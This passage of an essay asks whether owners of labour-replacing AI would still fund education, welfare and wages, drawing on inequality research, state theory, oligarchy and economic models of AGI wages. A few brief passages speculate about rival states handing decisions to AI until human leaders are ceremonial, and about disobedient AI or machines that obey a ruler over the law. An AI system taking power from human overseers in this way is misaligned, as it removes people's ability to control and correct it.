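Rich people might also suffer from inequality without realising it. The epidemiologists Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett made this claim famous in *The Spirit Level* (2009). They compared rich countries, and separately American states, and found that the more unequal places did worse on many problems. *The Spirit Level at 15* (2024) lists mental health, drug abuse, imprisonment, trust and violence among them. Wilkinson and Pickett argued that inequality makes people anxious about status, which makes them unhappy and harms their physical health, and that this affects people well above the bottom of society. Infant mortality, for example, was lower in Sweden than in England and Wales in every occupational class, including the highest.

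If they are right, a selfish elite has a reason to share even if nobody ever robs or infects it. But the book never compares more than 50 places at once, and compares only 12 countries on mental illness, as Sommet and Elliot (2022) point out in *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness*. With so few cases, a study has at most a 29 percent chance of detecting a weak correlation of 0.2. Such studies would miss many real effects, and their striking published results are more likely to be flukes.

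Sommet and Elliot instead used survey answers from 13,266 people in 279 American counties between 2006 and 2016 to test whether people became less happy when inequality in their county rose. A typical rise in inequality went with a 0.87 percent increase in reported happiness, which could be chance. In three smaller surveys that followed the same people over several years, the change ranged from a fall of 1.27 percent to a rise of 1.75 percent. They had decided that an effect was too small to matter if it changed the odds of a happier answer by less than about a fifth, and all of these results were below that threshold.

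Nicolas Sommet was once "totally convinced" by *The Spirit Level*, according to *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026), a profile published by his own research centre, LIVES Centre. In November 2025, he and four colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature*, pooling 168 studies of more than 11 million people in 38,335 places. On average, life satisfaction differed so little between more and less equal places that the team treated the difference as zero. They then checked this result against the Gallup World Poll, which had surveyed some two million people in more than 150 countries.

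The studies of mental health did show some harm at first, as earlier reviews had. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health* describes one review that put the risk of depression 19 percent higher in more unequal populations, and another that found a very weak link, 0.06 of a standard deviation, with mental health problems in general. But Conversable Economist's *Economic Inequality Does Not Cause Lower Subjective Ratings of Well Being* (2026) quotes the *Nature* team's explanation that small, noisy studies with large effects were more likely to be published. When the team corrected for this, the link between inequality and mental health shrank to roughly nothing. Inequality was still associated with worse mental health in lower-income samples and with lower well-being where inflation was high, but with slightly higher well-being where inflation was low.

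There is little reason to think that ordinary increases in inequality make the average person miserable, and even less to think they make the rich miserable. The exceptions were poorer people, whom a selfish elite could ignore, and places with high inflation, where an elite could try to lower inflation instead of sharing its wealth.

This evidence does not extend to a world in which a few people own everything. In Sommet and Elliot's data, the average county scored 0.45 on the Gini index, which runs from 0 when all households have the same income to 1 when one household has all of it. Within a county, the score typically varied by about 0.01. If only the owners had any income, the index would be close to 1, and no survey covers anything like that. The *Nature* study also concerns inequality, while the degradation critique mostly concerns destitution. A very unequal society could still have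 no one sleeping in the street, and its rich might enjoy living there very much.

### A hundred owners and one bill

Even if the owners know exactly what they stand to lose, they may still fail to pay. Suppose 100 owners hold all the machines. Keeping everyone else healthy, educated and safe costs $100 billion a year, and the result is worth $3 billion a year to each owner. Together they would gain $300 billion for $100 billion, so all of them would vote for a scheme that charged each owner $1 billion a year.

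Without such a scheme, nobody pays. No owner will spend $100 billion to get $3 billion of enjoyment, or volunteer a $1 billion share. If society improves in proportion to the money spent, one share makes a hundredth of the difference, which gives its owner $30 million of enjoyment and the other 99 owners $2.97 billion in total. Each owner does better to keep the billion and enjoy whatever the others pay for. All 100 can work this out, so they end up in a ruined society, even though each would rather have paid a share along with the others.

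Economists call this free riding. The usual remedy is a tax, which works if some government can still make owners pay. Another remedy is a conditional pledge, in which each owner promises to pay if enough others do. In the example, 34 owners could cover the whole bill at about $2.94 billion each and still come out slightly ahead, but every owner would rather be among the 66 who pay nothing.

De Swaan's history describes many people in this position. Medieval farmers wanted someone to feed the vagrants who might otherwise rob the harvest, but each preferred that a neighbour do it. Priests helped by announcing how much everyone should give and making the giving public, and parishes learned to punish those who held back. Later, towns faced the same problem. A town that admitted the destitute would attract them from the whole region, so each town drove them on to the next. The deadlock broke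 when towns built workhouses in the false belief that the inmates would earn their keep. By the time the towns discovered their mistake, many workhouses were already standing, and central governments used what little money they had to persuade the towns to keep them open.

Owners of AI might prevent free riding better than medieval farmers did, because a hundred people can know one another and notice who has not paid. They may also become rich enough that free riding stops being a problem. If each owner became a hundred times richer and came to value a decent society at $300 billion a year, while the cost stayed at $100 billion, any one of them would be willing to pay it alone. A single dictator would have nobody to free ride on. Free riding is therefore most dangerous when owners are fairly numerous, only moderately rich and beyond the reach of any government. An owner in a race with rivals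 may feel only moderately rich at any level of wealth.

### Leaving

Elites who can leave a country have less reason to improve it, and money is the easiest thing for them to move abroad. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, Andersen, Johannesen, Lassen and colleagues (2017) compared changes in countries' oil income with the bank deposits that their residents held in tax havens. The deposits rose with oil income only in countries where rulers faced weak checks on their power. They estimate that about 15 percent of the windfall in autocracies went into secret accounts, money that rulers could have used to improve the capital cities they lived in.

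But a ruler who spoils his society has to live in it or find somewhere better. The Brazilian business leader with a flat in New York could walk there because Americans had paid for the city's police, parks and schools. A few rich Brazilians can free ride in this way, but they could not if American owners also stopped paying. If AI replaced labour everywhere and every elite counted on moving abroad, there might be no decent society left to move to. Moving abroad is therefore a weaker answer to the critique in a fully automated world than it is today, unless the owners can build a refuge of their own.

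The Highland Clearances show how landowners who lived elsewhere treated people who were in their way. Scottish clan chiefs had once wanted many tenants because the tenants fought for them. After the government broke the clans' military power following the rising of 1745, a tenant was worth mainly the rent, and sheep farmers began to offer much more for the same land. Landlords evicted thousands of families. On the huge Sutherland estate, agents emptied whole inland valleys in the early nineteenth century, moved the people to small plots on the coast and burned their house timbers so that they could not return. The owners, the Countess of Sutherland and her husband, Lord Stafford, had one of the largest fortunes in Britain and spent most of their time in England, so they were rarely there to notice any loss of company and culture in the valleys.

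In the western islands, some landlords at first did the opposite. They needed people to gather and burn seaweed for kelp, an ash that glass and soap makers used, so they lobbied for a law in 1803 that made emigration more expensive. When the price of kelp collapsed in the 1820s, several landlords began paying for their tenants' passage to Canada. This is an unusually clear case of the incentive version, because the landlords' treatment of their tenants changed with the value of the tenants' work.

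The record is mixed, though. Lord Stafford spent heavily on roads and harbours for the people his agents had moved. During the potato famine of the 1840s, Norman MacLeod of Dunvegan, on the Isle of Skye, spent so much on feeding his tenants that he ruined himself and had to take a job as a clerk in London. He lived among them, so the degradation critique would predict his generosity, but a sense of duty explains it at least as well. Landlords also gained from evictions because they could use the land for sheep. Owners of AI would have the same motive only if people occupied land or used energy that could be put to better use by machines.

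### Walls and machine guards

Owners who stay can try to keep the damage outside, but this is expensive at present. In *Guard Labor* (2006), the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev counted the people whose role is to protect property and enforce rules rather than to produce anything. Their broadest count, which includes soldiers and workplace supervisors as well as police and private guards, came to roughly a quarter of the American labour force. They also found that more unequal countries tend to have more guard labour. This gives the rich a selfish reason to prefer equality, since labour spent on guarding produces no goods.

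If the guards are machines, most of that reason disappears. Machines draw no wages, and using them as guards doesn't take workers away from other useful work. Suppose an owner now pays $50 million a year for human guards, but could live safely without them if the owner's city spent an extra $40 million on its poor. Paying for the poor would be cheaper than paying the human guards, but if machine guards cost $1 million, the owner would choose the machines. AI could also make a decent society cheaper to provide, so the comparison depends on which cost falls faster. But guard drones are much simpler to supply than a good life for everyone they keep out.

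A cholera outbreak in north-eastern Brazil in 1993 gives some idea of how this would work for disease. Hossain and colleagues quote an account of Aldeota, a wealthy enclave where luxury hotels washed vegetables in bleach. Residents treated their private wells with chloride, forbade their children to play with poorer children, and quietly dismissed the maids, cooks and nannies who lived in infected neighbourhoods. Servants are one of the last links between the health of the rich and the health of the poor, and a household with robots would not have them.

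Private protection may also weaken support for public protection. Anbarci, Escaleras and Register argue in *From Cholera Outbreaks to Pandemics* that countries provide more clean water when incomes are higher and more equal. One plausible reason is that rich people with good wells see little point in paying for a public water supply.

In Carvalho's tail-risk scenario, many public goods could become "club goods", which members share and outsiders cannot use, as with a private park. These could include scientific research, especially on genetic engineering and ageing. This possibility is the most serious reply to the degradation critique, because a club also solves the free-rider problem by excluding owners who don't pay. The 100 owners who would never agree to fund a decent society for eight billion people might easily fund one for themselves, their families and a few thousand friends.

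Still, the congressman was complaining partly about the protection itself: the lights, the security staff and the bulletproof car. Drones might be cheaper and less conspicuous than guards, but he still couldn't go for a walk outside the walls. To satisfy him, the club would have to be large enough that he didn't want to leave it.

### What machines could not replace

The degradation critique is weakest about services, because machines that can do nearly all paid work can cook, clean, teach and nurse, and they could keep the owners' streets safe. They could also do much of the research that a ruined public would no longer do, and an owner who wants a cure for cancer may not care whether a person or a machine finds it.

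Art and sport are harder to replace with machines. A machine may write a better novel than any living author, but some readers want to know what it was like for another person to live a life, and a football match between robots differs from one between people. The main problem for a ruling group of a few thousand would be a lack of variety, because great players are rare and such a small population would produce very few of them. An owner who cares about this has a reason to want millions of other people to be well fed and free to practise.

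Esteem is harder still, because its value depends on who gives it. Adam Smith thought rich people enjoy their wealth largely because it attracts attention. Hegel argued that a master gains little by forcing a slave to acknowledge him, since he does not regard the slave as someone whose opinion counts. Rulers would likewise gain little from praise by people who would lose their income for withholding it. An AI companion would admire its owner because it was built to, though some owners would probably settle for that.

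An owner who wants real esteem needs people who can safely refuse it. Paying them an allowance that the owner could cancel would not be enough, because they would have reason to flatter the owner to keep it. They would need an income that is secure whatever they say, and perhaps a vote. The critique therefore gives rulers a selfish reason to limit their own power as well as to share their wealth.

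The weakness of this argument is that rulers who want esteem may not need many people to provide it. Some politicians and founders plainly do want the love of a whole nation. But aristocrats have often cared mainly about the opinion of other aristocrats. Hossain and colleagues found something similar in Bangladesh, where the elite were more concerned with other parts of the elite than with the poor. An owner with such tastes could get all the esteem he wanted from a few thousand rich and independent people, and what happened to everyone else would make no difference to him.

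## The case that there is no single ruling class with one preference

The 100 owners who failed to share the cost of a decent society all wanted the same thing and had no government over them. Rich people today disagree about tariffs, immigration and who should be president, and they live under governments that can tax them, break up their companies or send them to prison. Some critics therefore object that the ruling-class preference argument assumes a unified ruling class that does not exist. They claim that owners do not control the state and that owners do not agree with one another. Either claim could be true without the other.

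### Why officials give way to business

Marxists, who have more reason than most to believe in a ruling class, have argued for decades about how it rules. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), the British political scientist Ralph Miliband argued that capitalists control the state fairly directly. Ministers, judges and senior officials tend to come from the same families and schools as company directors and share their outlook. The theorist Nicos Poulantzas reviewed the book in the *New Left Review*, where the Miliband–Poulantzas debate ran until 1976. Poulantzas thought that officials' schools and friends explained little. In his view, a capitalist state has to keep capitalism going whoever staffs it, and it does this best with some independence from capitalists, because it must sometimes overrule particular owners for the good of the rest. Miliband replied in *The capitalist state*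 that this view turned officials into servants of a system and made it hard to explain why it matters whether fascists or democrats are in office.

If Miliband was right, labour-replacing AI might not change whom officials listen to, and officials would help owners stop paying people. On Poulantzas's account, the state would drop whatever spending capitalism no longer required, which might include most schools. But neither theory clearly explains why ministers who dislike business so often give way to it.

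In a 1977 essay, republished by Jacobin as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, the American sociologist Fred Block argued that owners know what is good for their own firms but generally don't know what keeps a society stable. In his account, officials have to think about stability because they lose power if society collapses. They need a healthy economy because it supplies the taxes and loans that pay for government, and because voters turn against a government that presides over unemployment and shortages. The health of the economy depends on how much owners invest, so owners have a veto over policy even if they never meet to discuss it.

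Block describes what happens when a left-wing government wins an election and tries to raise wages and welfare. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. Firms raise prices to protect their profits. The government responds with controls on prices, imports and the movement of money abroad, which further frighten owners, who stop investing. Unemployment rises, goods run short, and the government loses office through an election, a revolt in parliament or a coup. Chile under Salvador Allende was one of Block's models. He thought conspiracies were "basically superfluous" because each owner's ordinary caution was enough to bring such governments down.

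Block argues that welfare states developed despite investors' veto because workers demanded most of the reforms, and officials often went along because larger programmes gave them more power. The biggest expansions came in major wars, in depressions and during postwar reconstruction, when the veto stopped working. In a depression, for example, most investors have already stopped investing, so a threat to stop has little force.

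### A veto without jobs

Block was writing about an economy full of workers. Suppose a company cancels a $1 billion factory because the governor has raised taxes. Today the region might lose 2,000 jobs, and the governor might lose the next election. An automated factory might have employed only 20 people, so cancelling it would cost the state some tax, say $30 million a year, but hardly anyone would be out of work. The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, observes that data centres already use vast amounts of capital and employ very few people.

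Labour-replacing AI would weaken the pressure that owners put on officials through voters' need for jobs, but strengthen the pressure they exert through the state's need for revenue. Voters who lived on state payments would not much care how many factories opened, as long as the payments arrived and the shops were full. But a government that drew most of its revenue from five AI companies could not afford to lose one. A data centre is hard to move, but a company can copy its AI to another country, so its threat to leave would be credible if a rival government had spare computers. A threat to stop work would be less credible, because obedient machines would keep working after the government seized them, provided that officials had the passwords and knew how to operate the machines.

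Workers without jobs would also lose the power to strike. In Block's account, pressure from workers was the main reason for reform, and officials could respond with either concessions or repression. In a democracy, people without jobs could still vote, so elected officials would depend on the majority as much as they do now and less on owners, which should lead to more redistribution. Officials in a dictatorship could end up depending on neither group, apart from their need for revenue.

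The transition could be worse than what follows it. While half the jobs remain, each is so valuable that a governor may give an employer almost anything to keep it. Owners could use their unusual influence during those years to write the rules for later ones.

Owners of AI might also use their influence foolishly. According to Block, business confidence rises whenever somebody restores order, however brutally. French businessmen welcomed Louis Bonaparte's coup in 1851 although it destroyed the parliament where their own representatives sat. Block concluded that capitalism is especially vulnerable to authoritarian rulers who can later act against capitalists. An owner of AI who backed a strongman for the sake of stability could make the same mistake, and would have less chance of correcting it if the strongman no longer needed businessmen.

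### Laws that owners did not want

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that law, democracy and institutions do more than ratify owners' interests. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had made a similar objection to Marxist theories. Miliband (1983), in *State Power and Class Interests*, quotes her view that a state has "a logic and interests of its own", which may differ from those of the dominant class. Skocpol (1980) applied this view to the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression, and concluded that Marxists of every kind had underrated the independent influence of state and party organisations.

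Laws can go against what owners want, as the Wagner Act of 1935 did. The Act protected the right of American workers to form unions and bargain through them. Most large employers fought it, but Congress passed it after an election that had increased the Democrats' already large majorities. Union membership then grew rapidly.

The Act is weaker evidence about a world without work. Workers had held huge strikes in 1934, and the Depression had already taken away the investors' veto, so officials were under pressure from workers and fairly free of pressure from investors. Krier's point also depends on government workers whom AI could replace. A court order binds a president because clerks, police officers and soldiers act on it, and most of them would refuse an order to ignore it. If machines did those jobs, the law would bind the president only if somebody had built them to obey the law over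 the president. Legislators could deal with this problem in advance, and they would have a selfish reason to, since a president with obedient machines would not need legislators either.

### Business leaders who cannot act together

Owners would find it easier to direct a government if they agreed on what they wanted from it. Some historians on the American left thought that the heads of the largest corporations did agree, and had designed many of the twentieth century's reforms to keep capitalism safe. In the essay collection *Revising state theory*, Block (1987) argues that this gives them too much credit. Many large firms guarded their independence too closely to share data, let alone run a country together. In 1975 two senators introduced a bill for national economic planning that mostly involved collecting better data, and the president of General Motors warned that it would take away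 people's freedom. When the Federal Trade Commission asked 345 corporations how much profit they made on each type of product, 117 refused, including General Electric and DuPont.

The sociologist Mark Mizruchi thinks business leaders once did better. In *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013), he describes the heads of the largest postwar companies as a fairly united group who accepted unions, regulation and a modest welfare state for the sake of stability. Many of them worked through the Committee for Economic Development, whose first chairman, Paul Hoffman of the carmaker Studebaker, later ran the Marshall Plan. Mizruchi attributes their moderation to an active government, strong unions, and the boards of the big banks, where executives from different industries met and could settle their differences.

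In the 1970s, under pressure from inflation, foreign competition and new regulations, companies organised against the government and the unions. They largely won, which left them with less reason to stay organised. The banks lost their central position as companies found other ways to borrow, and the takeovers of the 1980s made executives focus on the share price. In Mizruchi's account, business leaders are now good at getting tax breaks for their own firms but rarely manage to do anything that would help business as a whole. For example, they could not agree on a way to control the cost of their employees' health insurance.

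People who could not manage that are unlikely to plan a world in which nobody else gets paid. But Mizruchi's history supports the critics less than it first seems to. The elite compromised when it was united, and when unions and the government were strong enough to force it to. When that pressure eased, business leaders became less united and less generous. This is roughly what we would expect from the incentive version of the argument, and it happened without any plan to abandon anyone. Unity also matters for the 100 owners, because they cannot agree to share the bill unless they can act together.

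### The one thing rich people agree on

The political scientist Jeffrey Winters argues in *Oligarchy* (2011) that very rich people need to share only one aim, which he calls wealth defence. They may disagree about religion, abortion and foreign policy, but they all want to keep what they have. Winters divides wealth defence into property defence, which means stopping anyone from seizing the wealth, and income defence, which means stopping the state from taxing away the income that wealth produces.

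How the rich protect their property and income depends on who has the weapons. Medieval barons kept their own soldiers and fought one another. In Indonesia, Suharto protected the fortunes of other rich people and could ruin anyone who displeased him. Rich Americans have given up private armies because courts and police protect their property, so they concentrate on defending their income, and pay lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to keep their taxes low.

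Wealth defence, as Winters describes it, is the best candidate for a preference that a ruling class shares, but it is narrower than the preference version needs. It concerns *C*, the cost of paying, and not *G*, the owner's feelings about other people. An owner who wants to defend a fortune will usually oppose a basic income funded by a wealth tax. The same owner might support one funded by a 3 percent tax if the alternative were confiscation of the whole fortune.

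AI could also upset the arrangement in which rich people rely on the state, not private armies, to protect their property. If owners could buy machine soldiers, some might prefer to defend their own property, and then each would have to worry about the others, as barons did. If governments prevented this, owners would depend on the state more than ever, because they would have no skills that it needed.

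### Owners who lose everything

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Fernando Borretti argues that governments will not let companies own autonomous weapons, just as they do not let them own nuclear weapons or fighter jets. He predicts a wartime seizure in which the owners, without such weapons, could do little but sue, and the people they had made redundant would not defend them.

Block's theory supports part of this account, since major wars are among the times when officials can ignore investors. But Borretti's comparison with fighter jets overlooks the influence AI could have inside government. Although governments buy jets from private companies, a jet cannot advise the ministry that regulates its maker or help write the regulations. A government that relied on a company's AI might struggle to expropriate that company. The result would depend on whether officials or the builders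 controlled the AI in the army and the ministries.

Borretti doesn't think the officials who seized the companies would last either. Human leaders have to sleep, and a country whose AI could order a counter-attack without waking them would have an advantage over one whose AI could not. Rival states would therefore hand one decision after another to AI until their leaders were ceremonial and no human elite had the power to act on its preferences.

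The landowners of the later Roman Empire are a precedent for an elite that gains control over the people below it and then loses power to those who command soldiers. Over several centuries, debt and rent had made many free farmers in the western provinces dependent on great estates, most of whose owners belonged to the senatorial class. In 332 the emperor Constantine ordered that tenants who fled be sent back. By then senators had largely stopped commanding armies, and the empire relied on professional soldiers, many recruited from beyond its frontiers. During the fifth century, military commanders and Germanic kings took over the western provinces. Some senators adapted by becoming bishops, and the scholar Cassiodorus served the Gothic kings of Italy as an official. But by about 700 the senatorial class no longer ruled in the West.

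Money protected the senators poorly, and it might do the same for people who are now trying to get rich before AI takes their jobs. The precedent is discouraging for everyone else because the senators fell more than a century after Constantine's law, and the descendants of many of their tenants went on farming for new masters. An important difference from AI is that Roman soldiers had ambitions of their own, whereas machines that reliably obeyed would have none. The Roman comparison therefore fits human commanders of machine armies, or AI that does not obey, better than it fits obedient robot guards.

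### The people who have both salaries and shares

The split within today's elite could begin in its lower ranks. James Burnham predicted in 1941 that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026) argues that managers rose instead by becoming capitalists themselves. The economist Branko Milanović calls the result "homoploutia", from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". A homoploutic person is in the top tenth of the population by income from work, income from capital and total income. About 3 percent of Americans qualify, compared with under 1 percent of Mexicans, and the American share has grown since the early 1980s.

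*La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian edition of Milanović and Gilman's essay, puts the capital income of homoploutic Americans at about $20,500 each a year, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. They can fall back on their salaries in a bad year for shares and on their shares if they lose a job. Milanović and Gilman think this arrangement is ending.

A family with $320,000 a year in salaries and $80,000 from investments would lose four-fifths of its income if AI replaced both parents at work and their investments paid the same as before. It would still be comfortable, but its interests would differ more from those of people who own large parts of AI companies. Such families include many of the lawyers, doctors and executives who now have the most political influence. They might campaign for a tax on the biggest fortunes, or they might equally oppose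 any tax on capital because their investments would be their only remaining source of income. Peter Turchin, who studies political instability, worries in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* about what disappointed law graduates may do.

In an earlier essay, *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanovic was less sure that homoploutic people would lose. He suggested that they might become more numerous, because they could spend their high incomes on shares in the most profitable companies. That is plausible if automation takes twenty years, but much less plausible if it takes three.

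The same essay predicts conflict among the owners. AI would make some existing capital and some skills worthless, ruining some capitalists as well as leaving workers unemployed. The richest "techno-lords" might not act as a class. One of them could lead the unemployed against the others, as ambitious aristocrats did in the last century of the Roman Republic.

Conflict of this kind can give elites a reason to pay poor people. In 123 BC the politician Gaius Gracchus had the Roman state sell grain to citizens at a low fixed price, and in 58 BC another politician, Clodius, made it free. Both wanted supporters in the assemblies and on the streets. A techno-lord who needed votes or a crowd would have a similar reason to be generous, so division among owners can raise *R*. The effect would be much smaller if techno-lords settled their conflicts with drones instead of human supporters.

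### Neglect by a divided elite

Drago and Laine can reply that their theory does not depend on a ruling class. It concerns powerful actors of any kind, and each employer can stop hiring people without consulting the others. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* has a similar later note clarifying that its main concern was humanity's collective position rather than inequality between people. Krugman adds that differences among owners make a shift of income from labour to capital worse, because most of the gain goes to a very small and very rich group whose political power is already growing.

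This reply succeeds completely for wages, because an employer can stop paying them by not replacing workers who leave. But redistribution programs such as public pensions continue until somebody changes the law, and a divided elite is bad at repealing popular laws.

But many of these programmes depend on wages. The United States pays for most of its public pensions with a payroll tax of 12.4 percent. If total wages halved, revenue from that tax would roughly halve too, and the government would need a new tax to keep paying. Supporters of the pension would have to get the new tax through Congress, while opponents would only have to stop it. Winters's oligarchs need not agree on how to run the country to block a tax they all dislike.

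Another reply is that it doesn't matter who wins, because the winner will face the same incentives. A general who seized the AI companies and abolished elections would gain no more by paying people than the shareholders did. This is partly right, but incentives depend on how a ruler holds power as well as on what machines can do. For a president who has to win elections, *R* includes votes. Expropriating the owners could therefore be the best outcome available to everyone else if an elected government did it, and the worst if a junta did.

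Some elites would still need votes or allies, so the incentive version of the argument does not show that elites in general would stop supporting people. It still supports a narrower claim about redistribution, that a ruler who needed neither would have little reason to continue it. Whether AI would produce such rulers depends on elections, courts and armies as well as the wishes of shareholders.

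The preference version is much weaker, because it requires a shared hostility that nobody has shown to exist, and a few exceptions could defeat it. If 1,000 equally rich owners had a combined income of $1,000 trillion a year, roughly eight times what the world produces now, and 50 of them each gave away a tenth of their income, 8 billion people would receive about $625 a year each. This is very little by American standards, but it would come from only 5 percent of the owners. If incomes grew another tenfold, each person would receive $6,250. To keep everyone else poor, the hostile owners would have to stop the generous ones from giving, which would require a government of their own.

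Defenders of the preference version could say that the average owner doesn't matter, because a struggle for sole power favours people who cannot bear to depend on anyone. Their claim would then be about the winner of that struggle rather than the whole class, which would make it more plausible but harder to test. Sulla won a Roman civil war in 82 BC and published lists of opponents whom anyone could kill for a reward, and some people were listed because they were rich. But a few years later he resigned as dictator and retired to the country.

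## Whether owners would still need people as workers or customers

Even a ruler who needed nobody's vote might want people as workers or customers. Many economists doubt that machines could make people worthless in either role, because dividing work between people and machines should still bring gains, and a company without customers makes no profit. If owners still benefit from people's work or purchases, *R* stays above zero and the incentive version fails, at least in part.

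### What comparative advantage guarantees

However good machines become, there should still be some work worth leaving to people, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Each side gains by doing the work for which it gives up least, even if one side does everything better. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. In the best-known example, from Ricardo, Portugal makes both wine and cloth with less labor than England but still gains by trading wine for English cloth.

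The principle of comparative advantage guarantees some trade, but the wage may be too low to live on. Suppose a machine costs $1 a day and writes 20 reports a day, so each report costs 5 cents. A person who writes 2 reports a day saves the owner 10 cents, and no owner will pay more than that for a day's work. The person can live on that wage only if 10 cents buys a day's food and shelter.

The wage would be higher if machines were scarce. If the owner could not get another machine, and this one could otherwise design drugs worth $1,000 a day, each report would cost $50 in lost drug design and the person could earn up to $100. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of this argument that compares AI to humans and humans to ants. Humans would be much less capable than the AI, but it might still find trading with them worthwhile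 because it always has other work it could do. How much humans get depends on how valuable that other work is and how cheaply someone can build another AI.

The simple theory also leaves out the time and money it takes to trade. If the machine has to check the person's reports, and checking one takes as long as writing one, the person saves no machine time and would not be worth hiring even for free.

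*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) identifies a deeper problem. Trade theory explains how best to use a country's existing workers, but it doesn't usually address whether they produce enough to cover the cost of keeping them alive. Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant when its wage falls below that cost. They cite the economist Wassily Leontief's comparison of workers with farm horses, whose role shrank and then disappeared when tractors arrived. A horse in 1950 could still pull a cart, but the work was worth less than the horse's feed. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 20 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960.

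Wages can fall close to zero even if some jobs remain that only people can do. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs a worker to press the machines' on-switch every morning. That worker is indispensable, but if millions of people compete for the job, it will pay almost nothing. They add that a more generous welfare system could raise the wage, because people who can afford to refuse a bad job have to be paid more to take it. Needing even a few workers therefore gives an owner an extra reason to oppose a basic income.

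### Wages set by the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what people would earn if machines could do all work while computing power remained limited. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. Using computing power for every job may still be wasteful, because the same chips could be doing more valuable work.

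Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, and "supplementary" work, which can stay fixed while everything else grows. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, while live theatre is probably supplementary. He proves that as computing power grows, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If only people produced energy, the rest of the economy would soon run short of it, so some computing power has to go to producing it too, though people may go on working beside the machines.

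In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, the economy's output *Y* is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the machines' computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace everyone who works, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. People and machines simply add together. A worker earns the value of the computing power that the worker saves, so someone whose job would take $3 an hour of computing earns $3 an hour.

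Labour's share of income is *H* divided by *Q* + *H*, where *H* is human work measured as computing power and *Q* is the computing power of machines. If *H* and *Q* are both 10 units, workers receive half of all income. If *Q* grows to 990, they receive 1 percent, although their wages have not changed. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that the economy's computing power could eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup>. Eight billion people would then supply less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total, and nearly all income would go to the owners of computing power.

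Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI. A group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If they earned less in the AI economy than they would in the zone, moving them would raise total output, which cannot happen in an economy that already uses everyone efficiently. Some professions could still lose badly, because the result applies only to total wages. A profession's pay includes a premium for scarcity as long as machines can't do one of its essential tasks, and the premium disappears when they can. If computing power is the main limit on automation, Restrepo expects a gradual transition in which total wages keep rising. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate each task, pay could drop suddenly in one profession after another.

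Supplementary work is less reassuring than it seems. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo argues that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. The paper suggests only that much of today's work "may never be automated", and its reason is discouraging. People keep such work when so many of them are available to do it that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

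In Restrepo's economy, owners would keep paying wages for purely selfish reasons, so *R* would not fall to zero. But they would not depend on the people they paid. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped working, while in the AGI economy "we would not be missed". A general strike would reduce the owners' output by a tiny fraction. Workers could earn decent wages and still have none of the bargaining power that, in Drago and Laine's account, made states look after them.

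### Whether the wage would buy food

Restrepo thinks workers as a group would not get poorer, while Korinek and Juelfs think they might be unable to live on their wages. Much of this disagreement is about land, energy and raw materials. Ten cents a day is a good wage if machines produce food and shelter so efficiently that they cost three cents a day. Korinek and Juelfs accept that prices could fall along with wages, and say labour becomes redundant only if wages fall faster than the cost of subsistence. They think this is likely if machines keep improving relative to people at turning energy and materials into products.

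Growing food takes land, which owners could also use to power machines. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land would generate roughly 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run a dozen or more of today's AI chips. If those chips earned even a few dollars a day after costs, their owner could outbid a person earning 10 cents a day for the land.

Restrepo's proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges that the proof fails otherwise, because workers in a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. He replies that AI would help increase the supply of both, and that even if it did not, wages and rents together would not fall, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But many people own no land, so rising rents would not make up for their falling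 wages. Highland tenants had the skills to farm their valleys and still had to leave when sheep farmers offered the landlords higher rents.

### While machines can do only some of the work

Before AI can do nearly everything, owners may need some workers more than they do now. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model an economy with three groups of workers: those AI can replace, such as translators and routine coders; those who build AI; and those who do other work, such as doctors and teachers. As AI improves, the translators' pay falls because it follows the price of AI. The doctors' pay rises in line with GDP, and the AI builders' pay rises faster because every other industry has to compete with AI companies to hire them.

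Jackson and Kanik also find that a monopoly on AI would slow these changes. The monopolist would charge more, so fewer firms would use AI and the translators' pay would fall less. Concentrated ownership, which the ruling-class argument treats as the danger, could therefore protect some wages for a while, but the economy would be smaller.

They also calculate how heavily the government would have to tax the AI builders to keep the translators as well off as before. This tax rate rises at first, as the translators lose pay, and later falls, because the AI builders become so rich that a smaller fraction of their income is enough. Compensating people is therefore hardest partway through, while the AI builders are only moderately rich.

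Manual workers may keep their bargaining power longest. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, suggest that a shortage of robots could temporarily benefit them at the expense of office workers, since manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work. This advantage would not last under labour-replacing AI, which by definition replaces plumbers as well as doctors and AI builders. Plumbers' pay could therefore rise in the 2030s and still collapse in the 2040s.

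### Work that people want a person to do

Some customers want a person to do the job even if a machine could do it better. Korinek and Juelfs call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They argue that these jobs can keep wages above subsistence only if customers can tell people from machines, still prefer people, and have enough income to pay them.

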